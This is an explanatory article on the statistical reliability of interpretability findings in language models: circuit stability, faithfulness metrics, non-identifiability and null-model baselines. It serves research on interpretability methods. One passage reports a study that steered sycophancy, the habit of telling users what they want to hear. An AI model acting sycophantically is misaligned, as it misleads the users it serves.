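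Researchers can often make a model more polite, or more likely to refuse, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations. Joshi and colleagues accept that this gives control over the behaviour. They doubt that it shows the model has an internal variable for politeness, because the added pattern may shift several concepts at once or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

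Whether the model studied is the model deployed depends partly on the product. The two differ if a developer compresses the weights before release or keeps training them afterwards. But even if the weights are identical, users will send prompts that the researcher never tried, and the researcher's results may not hold for them. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model failed on paraphrases, steering interventions misfired on unfamiliar inputs, and classifiers trained on activations broke down when the data changed.

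Some researchers answer that an intervention is worth having if it works, regardless of why it works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a similar view to Nanda and others, who propose judging interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. That seems reasonable for exploration, and for tools that people can monitor and replace. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task predicts success elsewhere only if the method has identified something that also matters there, so anyone who relies on the tool in a new setting still has to establish whether it works in that setting.

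### Sufficient and necessary components

Researchers who patch a component and see a behaviour change often call that component the mechanism of the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues object that this conflates sufficiency with necessity. A component is sufficient if acting on it is enough to produce the effect, and necessary if the behaviour would not have occurred without it.

In an invented example, two heads, A and B, each copy the name "Mary". The score is 3.0 when at least one of them has its clean value and 0 when neither does. A researcher who starts from the clean run and overwrites A sees no change, because B still has its clean value, and may conclude that A plays no part. A second researcher starts with both heads at their altered values and restores only A. The score rises from 0 to 3.0, and this researcher may conclude that A is the mechanism. Both researchers measured correctly,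 but both conclusions are wrong because A is sufficient for the behaviour on this prompt but not necessary for it.

GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this, since other heads began copying the name when Wang and colleagues switched off the name-mover heads. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to patch in both directions, breaking the behaviour in a clean run and restoring it in an altered one. In the example, patching both ways would show that A can produce the behaviour and that something else can too, but not what else. A researcher would have to rule out every alternative of the relevant kind before calling A the only mechanism. Overwriting groups of heads together would at least find B for one prompt, but the number of possible groups grows very fast with the number of heads.

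### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also used the ladder in a pilot study of 186 claims, comparing the rung of the method behind each claim with the rung that the claim's wording suggests. For example, activation patching counts as middle-rung evidence, while "this head performs the task" counts as a top-rung claim because it suggests a complete account of what the head does.

Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, extracted the claims and rated them first. Seven models, including Opus, then rated all 186 claims independently. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the raters, and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those 43, 84% needed no correction.

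In the main ratings, the wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of the claims, with an uncertainty range of about 44% to 63%. It was two rungs higher for 12.4% of the claims, typically those that a model "encodes" something, based only on a classifier. The overall rate drops to 47.0% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Papers on finding circuits had a higher average rate (64%) than applied papers (35%).

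The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.66 for the rung of the method and 0.56 for both the rung of the wording and the gap between the two. It was only 0.11 for the raters' confidence in their own ratings. Opus was less confident about larger gaps, averaging 4.0 out of 5 for two-rung gaps and 4.9 where there was no gap, but given the low agreement, this pattern may be specific to Opus. The alpha of 0.56 matters more for the headline figure. Models trained on much of the same literature may also share mistakes, so the ratings could be less reliable than the agreement between them suggests.

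The coding was also strict, treating "may encode" as "encodes" and ignoring any qualification later in the paper. The 53.5% figure does not measure range, because it compares rungs and not prompts. A paper could word its causal claim correctly and still extend it from fifteen templates to all of English without being counted in the 53.5%.

### From one prompt to many

An effect of −2.5 on one sentence supports a claim only about that sentence, that replacement value and that score. A claim this narrow needs no error bar, and asking for one would misapply the stability requirement. The claim can be useful, for instance to someone investigating why a model gave a particular harmful answer.

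A claim about a family of prompts has a different estimand, the exact quantity that a study is trying to measure. Méloux and colleagues define it as the average effect over all pairs of clean and altered prompts in the family:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

The researcher has to define the family of prompts and how the altered versions are produced, draw a sample, and report the spread of the effects as well as their average. Suppose 200 randomly drawn pairs give an average effect of −2.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the family's average runs from about −2.3 to −1.9, so the researcher can be fairly sure that overwriting the head lowers the score on average. But if the effects follow a bell curve, overwriting the head would raise the score on about 4% of prompts. The researcher should therefore claim only that the head supports the right name on average. Real effects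 can vary much more from prompt to prompt than in this example.

If the researcher chose this head from GPT-2 small's 144 because it had the largest effect on the same 200 pairs, the −2.1 is probably exaggerated, since the largest of many noisy estimates is usually large partly by chance. Measuring the head's effect on a fresh sample of pairs from the family would correct that.

A fresh sample can't justify a claim about everything the model does, because the family of sentences it comes from covers only a small part of the model's behavior. Joshi and colleagues recommend that the field use the theory from causal inference of when an effect measured in one population carries over to another. To apply it, researchers must state what differs between the two populations and what stays the same. If a researcher assumes that the head responds only to which name has appeared once, the effect should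 survive a change of verb or setting, and the researcher can check that with a few hundred new sentences. The assumption doesn't determine what happens in a story with three characters who are each named once, so a claim that includes such stories needs its own experiments.

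## How much circuits change when prompts and settings change

Méloux and colleagues, who treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, tested how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts and the search settings. They used GPT-2 small and two Meta models with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. One of their three tasks used the sentence about Mary and John. In another, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. In the third, it should choose the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun.

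### From scores to a circuit

These circuits consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs per edge for each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts.

Most researchers instead use an estimate that takes less computation, edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change that a patch would make to an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes in response to very small changes in that value. The estimate is good if the score changes linearly with the edge's value and can be far off otherwise. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the altered prompt.

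The researcher then averages these estimates, or scores, over the prompts, keeps the edges with the largest averages, and removes any that no longer lead anywhere. The researcher also has to choose whether to use the mean or the median, which altered values to patch in, and how many edges to keep.

### Variation across prompts and error in the average

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small on the names task and the years task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise. They conclude that the signal for any single edge is weak and that finding stable circuits from a limited sample is precarious.

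However, an average can be precise even when effects vary a lot, as with the 200 pairs of prompts in the last section. Suppose that patching an edge changes the score by 2 on half of all prompts and by 0 on the rest. The mean effect and the standard deviation are both 1. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a researcher can estimate the mean to within about 0.1 from 100 prompts and about 0.01 from 10,000. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the standard deviation, because the effect really does differ between the two halves.

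By the same arithmetic, 100 prompts would be enough to estimate an edge's average to within about 5%, if the edge had the exact spread that Méloux and colleagues found. EAP's estimates would need more prompts. They may also be consistently too high or too low, which a larger sample wouldn't correct.

Small errors in the averages can still produce large differences between circuits, because each edge is either included or left out. If the cut-off is 1.0 and the error is 0.1, an edge with a true average of 1.3 is included almost every time, while one with a true average of 1.0 is included half the time.

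### What resampling did to the circuits

Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each. They compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same source.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Edges shared by two circuits of equal size | Mean index where all three changes were tried |
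|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 72% | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.80 |

The last column leaves out the verb task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. The verb task also raises the bootstrap average in the first row, because its circuit in GPT-2 small had only one edge and was the same in every resample. Without that circuit, the average is 0.50.

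They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations of model and task they resampled, only the one with a one-edge circuit passed.

Circuits can share a stable core of edges even when the index is near 0.56. If 10 edges always appeared and 26 others each appeared half the time, two searches would each return about 23 edges and have 16 or 17 in common, for an index of about 0.56. Something like this may have happened in GPT-2 small on the years task, where searches with many different settings found different edges in the same small part of the network. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and seven of those appeared in more than 70% of the circuits.

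Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than drawing a new one, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives rewording while individual edges fluctuate with the sample. But the circuits also differed greatly in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the average circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differed from the full model's) was 0.66 with bootstrap resamples and 0.15 with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the experiments probably differed in some other way. The ranking in the table is therefore weak evidence about which kind of change matters most.

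Under the bootstrap, the Llama circuits for names and verbs disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. The verb circuits were among the more stable, with an index of 0.66 to 0.69, but a circuit that disagrees with the model on three out of four prompts explains little, no matter how often it reappears.

Part of this variation may come from the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that patches edges one at a time and discards those that make little difference. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

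### Different edges, similar behaviour

Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings while keeping the data fixed. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the years task, they compared seven circuits with the median circuit, the most typical of the set. The last column below is calculated from the sizes and the index.

| Setting | Edges | Error | Jaccard index with median circuit | Edges shared with it |
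|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median of scores | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, average values patched in | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 28 |
| The same, with a separate average for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, values from the altered prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
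| Gradient at the two end points only | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 13 |

Six of the seven circuits have an error near 0.20, while their overlap with the median circuit runs from 0.086 to 1. Structural stability (getting the same edges again) is therefore different from functional stability (getting a circuit that behaves the same way). The Jaccard index measures only structure, and it also falls when circuits differ in size. One of the 16-edge circuits lies entirely inside the 28-edge circuit, but its index is 0.571. Most of the 10-edge circuit's edges do differ, since it shares only three with the 28-edge circuit.

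The five settings that patch in values from the altered prompt produce the same error to two decimal places, and a finer measure of how far the outputs differ also agrees to two digits. On the names task, a circuit with 3 edges and one with 12 both have an error of 0.69. This could mean that very different sets of edges do the same job, but perhaps none of these circuits contributes much and the error mostly reflects how the model behaves with nearly everything patched. The error of an empty circuit would settle the matter, but the results don't include it.

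Bayat Makou and colleagues provide better evidence from a copying task in five open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should repeat the target. They sorted words into four groups by how common they are and used ACDC to find 75 circuits, running three separate searches for each condition.

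Repeated searches on words from the same group produced circuits with an average overlap index of 0.795 in the smallest model and only 0.385 in the largest. Circuits for common and rare words differed slightly more than circuits from these repeated searches, which could suggest that the model handles rare words differently. However, edges found only for one group helped almost as much on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between groups also left the computation intact.

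In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules used different components and found that the same tests distinguished the two.

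*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar result in Google's Gemma-2-2B, with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Circuits from two random draws of prompts had edge overlaps of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The steering patterns the researchers derived from each circuit were nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 out of 1, and reduced the unwanted behaviour by nearly the same amount. This is reassuring for steering the model, but it is weaker evidence for the circuit as an explanation, because the method averages over many features and so hardly depends on which edges the search found.

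These models are all far smaller than frontier models, and the tasks mostly have short answers that are easy to score. Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and related methods, and they note that instability may look different in open-ended writing or less clear-cut reasoning. They expect other methods to be unstable too, because those methods also average over a sample and then keep only some edges. The low overlap between ACDC circuits supports this expectation. In both studies, overlap was also generally lower in the larger models, but the range of sizes is too narrow to predict overlap in a model hundreds of times larger.

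### Testing circuits that researchers had already published

Before the variance study, other researchers had asked whether well-known circuits deserved their reputation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote down what an ideal circuit would do and turned each property into a statistical test:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
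- Independence: without the circuit, the rest of the network should perform in a way that bears no relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an edge from a path added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences, found in a small transformer, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The two GPT-2 small circuits, one for names and one for years, failed all three.

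Despite these failures, the two GPT-2 circuits aren't arbitrary, because both were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the names circuit and about half from the years circuit with little loss. If half of a circuit's edges make little difference, a repeated search may well find different ones.

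A circuit passes the test for equivalence or independence when the test finds no evidence against that property, so almost any circuit could pass if a researcher used very few prompts. This weakness matters if people use the tests for approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real failure. The tests also don't check whether a new sample would lead to the same circuit.

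A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. They usually patch everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their names circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices, such as patching edges instead of whole heads or using values from one altered prompt instead of an average over many. Depending on the choices, scores could go above 100% or below 0%.

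A circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.0 out of 2.05, or 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of percent on single prompts. They took the wide spread as a sign that the names circuit works on average but not on many individual prompts.

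Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a more benign explanation for the extreme scores. These tend to occur where the full model has almost no preference, as on the second prompt above, because dividing by such a small preference turns a small difference into a huge percentage. When they measured the gap directly, without dividing, it was usually smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers better than it explains the ordinary spread, which Miller and colleagues also found to be large.

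Two settings can produce different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues examined one of the compiled transformers, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit when it is tested by replacing its value with zero, which breaks the model, but not when it is tested by substituting the value from another input, which changes nothing. Once the researchers defined the correct circuit according to the kind of replacement used, all three automatic search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

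This complicates the table of seven settings. EAP and EAP-IG are meant to estimate the same quantity, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Patching in an average instead of a value from the altered prompt changes the question, so the two circuits could differ and both be right. In Yu's approach, analysts vary choices that suit the problem equally well. That includes the choice between EAP and EAP-IG, but may not include the choice of what to patch in.

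### When different prompts use different parts of the model

Wu and colleagues tried to separate instability that better methods could remove from instability that comes from the model. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they found circuits for one sentence template at a time, using four samples of 1,000 prompts each. Their scoring method tracks how an edge's value changes between the altered and clean prompts, whereas EAP-IG in effect assumes the value changes steadily. Circuits from their method overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the instability under resampling was estimation error.

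The differences between templates remained even with better scoring. In GPT-2 small, the templates for the verb task fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers a whole task. In one case they describe, a patch based on a circuit from another prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones.

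That conclusion rests mainly on comparing edges, and Bayat Makou and colleagues had shown that different edges can perform the same function. A stronger test is to run the circuit from one kind of prompt on another kind. Rai, Geva and Yao did this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), with four tasks in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, such as a names task with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each from 600 prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the chance variation, which they estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts.

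Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of task variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine pairs, so rewording a task doesn't always make the model use a different mechanism.

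Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search, so some failures to transfer may come from circuits that a second search would have improved. A drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is probably too large to explain this way. Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

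They also mixed two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and the boxes, in one dataset. The separate circuits for the two tasks barely worked on each other's prompts, but the search on the mixed dataset returned a single circuit with edges from both. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Such a circuit could even be stable under the bootstrap, because about half the prompts in every resample would come from each task. High faithfulness and high stability together therefore wouldn't show that the model uses one mechanism.

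### Circuits with a guarantee

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that rarely change. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete prompts at random, run an existing circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, such as 90%. If the search neither consistently includes nor consistently excludes an edge, the method counts it as undecided and leaves it out.

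This yields a mathematical guarantee. For the years task, the researchers deleted each prompt with a probability of 99% in each run. If someone changes 50 prompts in the dataset, the chance that a given run deletes all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, and the change has no effect on those runs. At worst, an edge loses its place in the other 39.5% of runs, so an edge that started with more than 90% of the votes keeps more than half. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the 1,000 runs are only a sample of the possible deletions.

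Anani and colleagues say that the circuit stays the same after any such edits, but their proof covers only the majority vote. An edge that falls from 91% to 60% of the votes keeps its majority but drops below the 90% threshold, so a new search could leave it out as undecided.

The circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 small, they matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the names task, 38% fewer on a harder version and 75% fewer on the years task. When the harder version's prompts contained unfamiliar distractions, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The researchers reported the best of nine settings for each task, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

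These circuits are also much larger than the ones in the variance study. The certified names circuit keeps about 4,200 edges, or 13% of those in GPT-2 small, while Méloux and colleagues' circuits for the same model and task had around 20. Both groups started from EAP-IG, but it is unclear whether certification would leave anything useful of a 20-edge circuit. Anani and colleagues have not tested larger language models. The guarantee also covers only changes to the prompts, not changes to the kind of patch or the scoring method.

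### Whether a stability bar penalises mechanisms that depend on context

If a model really uses different parts for different prompts, a strict stability requirement might reject a correct finding. A stability test could also miss the variation between prompts. Suppose an edge has an effect of 2 on half of 100 prompts and 0 on the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would pass every bootstrap test because its average stays close to 1. The researcher would report a stable edge and might never notice that it does nothing on half the prompts.

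Certification could also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out edges that matter. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts for the years task, so with 99% deletion each run used one prompt on average. An edge that matters on half the prompts would appear in roughly half of these runs, well short of 90%, and the method would exclude it. That may suit a researcher looking for parts that every prompt uses, but it could be a serious omission for a safety reviewer, who is often looking for a mechanism that switches on only in certain contexts.

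The objection is therefore strong against a single stability standard for a whole task, but much weaker when the claim names the context. If the edge matters only when the sentence mentions the recipient first, the researcher can say so and test the two kinds of sentence separately. The effect is then 2 in every sentence that mentions the recipient first and 0 in every other sentence, so both findings are fully stable.

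A researcher could use this as an excuse for instability, dividing the prompts after the fact until every unstable circuit looked like several stable ones. Rai and colleagues group prompts by which edges seem to matter, then test those groups as hypotheses by comparing how faithful the circuits are. As with the two kidney tests, a grouping chosen after seeing the results needs checking on fresh data. Researchers can do this by predicting which circuit will work on new sentences.

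The 0.8 threshold raises a similar problem because it applies to the overlap between edges. A claim that GPT-2 small uses 20 particular edges should have to meet it. A claim that the model copies the name through a few late attention heads could hold at a much lower overlap, if the different circuits all pass through those heads and work on each other's prompts. When overlap is low, a researcher can run each circuit on the others' prompts and look for groups of prompts that behave differently. If the circuits fail on each other's prompts and no grouping explains why, the most likely causes are too small a sample or overly noisy scores. The next step would be to add prompts or use exact patching on the borderline edges.

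## Explanations that are repeatable but not unique

High overlap between searches can also mislead. A method may return the same circuit every time only because it always breaks ties the same way, even though a completely different circuit fits the model equally well.

### When either of two components is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network that takes an input of 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. As with the two heads that each copied "Mary", switching off either one alone doesn't change the output. This is overdetermination, where several internal pathways are each sufficient to produce a behaviour.

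To find a circuit, a researcher keeps some components, sets the others to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass this check for both inputs. {A} and {B} are equally faithful but share no components, so their Jaccard index is 0.

Suppose a search method tries components in alphabetical order and stops at the first circuit that works. It returns {A} from every bootstrap resample and gets a perfect stability score of 1. A method that picks {A} or {B} at random with equal probability averages only 0.5, although its instability is the only clue that there are two pathways. Yu's framework partly protects against this because it calls for varying the method as well as the data, and a method that returned {B} would expose the problem. But if every available method returns {A}, repeating the search will never reveal {B}.

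More data wouldn't help, because the network has only two possible inputs and the researcher has tried both. In statistical terms, the circuit is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one answer. It helps to run a different kind of experiment, in which the researcher sets one component to a chosen value and compares the network's output with what each circuit implies. Omitting a component from a circuit amounts to fixing it at 0, so that circuit implies that changing the component has no effect.

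| Test | Network's output | {A} implies | {B} implies | {A, B} implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. The experiment was easy to choose here because the wiring was known. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. Patching in both directions also helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that restoring clean values reveals parallel components like these, while breaking a clean run reveals components in series, where the output needs all of them.

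The paper turns this example into a general way of judging explanations. An explanation is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in that should give the same answers as the network to a declared set of causal questions. The researcher chooses the questions and how much each one counts (μ), the explanations to consider (E), and a measure of error (D). The average error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E_q∼μ[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

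Here q(C) is the network's answer to question q, and Sₑ(q) is the explanation's answer. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher has declared irrelevant. If the first two rows of the table are the only questions, all three circuits have an error of 0. If all six rows count equally, {A} and {B} each have an error of one third, and {A, B} still has an error of 0.

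Circuit faithfulness and interchange-intervention accuracy both fit this scheme, each with its own set of questions. A researcher can still choose questions that favour a particular answer, but readers can see the choice. When several explanations tie, the researcher should report them all. In the example, the report should say that either pathway is consistent with the data.

### How many explanations fit a network

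In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a separate paper from their study of circuit variance, Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that fit very small networks. They trained the networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

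They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every interchange intervention gave the predicted result. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

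As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but four logic gates are far simpler than English.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. In one circuit that the researchers list in full, a neuron receives signals from two others. The first signal is off only when both of the circuit's inputs are 1, and the second is on only when both are 0. One reading is that the neuron turns on if either signal is on, and another is that it copies the first signal. These differ only when the first signal is off and the second is on, which no input can cause. A researcher who treated such readings as equivalent would count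 fewer explanations, but there would still be 85 circuits.

Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some evidence comes from pretrained language models. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz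 could test them all.

The questions required two steps, such as getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the neurons' values from a question whose answer was the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer to the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the values of random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to flip the preference.

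This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. For the separate subsets, Yavuz also measured only the models' scores and did not have them write out answers. Copying in values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer substantially, so part of the effect is plain disruption. The experiment shows that several sets of neurons can shift a model away from its answer, but it does not show how the model normally arrives at that answer.

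### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, signals in parts of its brain appeared to be related to the task. The researchers had run a very large number of tests without correcting for that number. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty tests of pure noise gives a positive result by chance.

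*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result from a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether patterns in its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Many of the correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations.

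A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier trained on those activations can learn which words tend to appear in good reviews. The activations really do contain this information, even though the network was never trained. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what a model has learned. A better one is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question.

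The test they propose is simple. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B random versions of it, and counts how many random versions score at least as high as the real one. If that number is k, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For 20 networks it is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. If even one random network matches the real one, p rises to 0.095. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to account for the multiple tests needs at least 239 random networks. Some null models take little compute even for large language models because they require no retraining.

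In a follow-up with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, every layer of the trained BERT predicted a review's tone far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. Only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks at predicting parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In a small Pythia model, the last layers predicted the latitude and longitude of places clearly better than random layers given the same word embeddings (the initial lists of numbers that stand for each token). This is good evidence that training added some geographical information beyond what the embeddings already held.

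Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in new examples. Researchers often score features this way when there are too many for people to read.

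The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control where the same word received a different random embedding every time it appeared. One possible reason for the overlap is that language already consists of many distinct items that each occur rarely, and random layers preserve that structure well enough for an autoencoder to find it.

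Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. The scores missed a difference between the features in random and trained networks. In random networks, a typical feature responded to one word or a few, while features in trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A description such as "responds to the word *red*" could accurately describe a feature in a random network. A high average score therefore shows that the descriptions fit the features, but not that the model learned to compute those features.

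### A finding that passes the usual checks

A weak explanation can also pass a comparison with random controls. Yavuz asked the smaller model Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two capital cities, and selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on reworded questions. On ten new questions, the same neurons reduced the preference by 24%, and one neuron had the largest effect every time.

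By most standards, this is a stable causal finding that also generalizes. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same values whatever the question was. They seem to support the answer by supplying a constant signal that the model needs. There was no sign that they hold anything about Paris or Stockholm, so the claim that they store the capital fails.

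This is an example of one of four kinds of failure that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random start or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation under consideration fits badly, as with the circuits that disagreed with Llama on most prompts.
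- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the study measured one thing and the claim is about another, as when the evidence shows that neurons matter and the claim is that they store a fact.

Resampling helps with estimation error, a measure of fit reveals misspecification, and null models catch many mismatches. None of these removes non-identifiability. In the network with two pathways, {A} would easily beat circuits from random networks but would still leave out the other pathway.

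The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources, overdetermination and underspecification. The remedy for overdetermination is more varied interventions. In underspecification, the range of permitted explanations is so wide that many of them fit the same evidence, and the usual remedy is to permit fewer. Underspecification mostly affects methods that only observe a network, but it can also undermine interventions if researchers have enough freedom in interpreting them.

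### When the translation does the work

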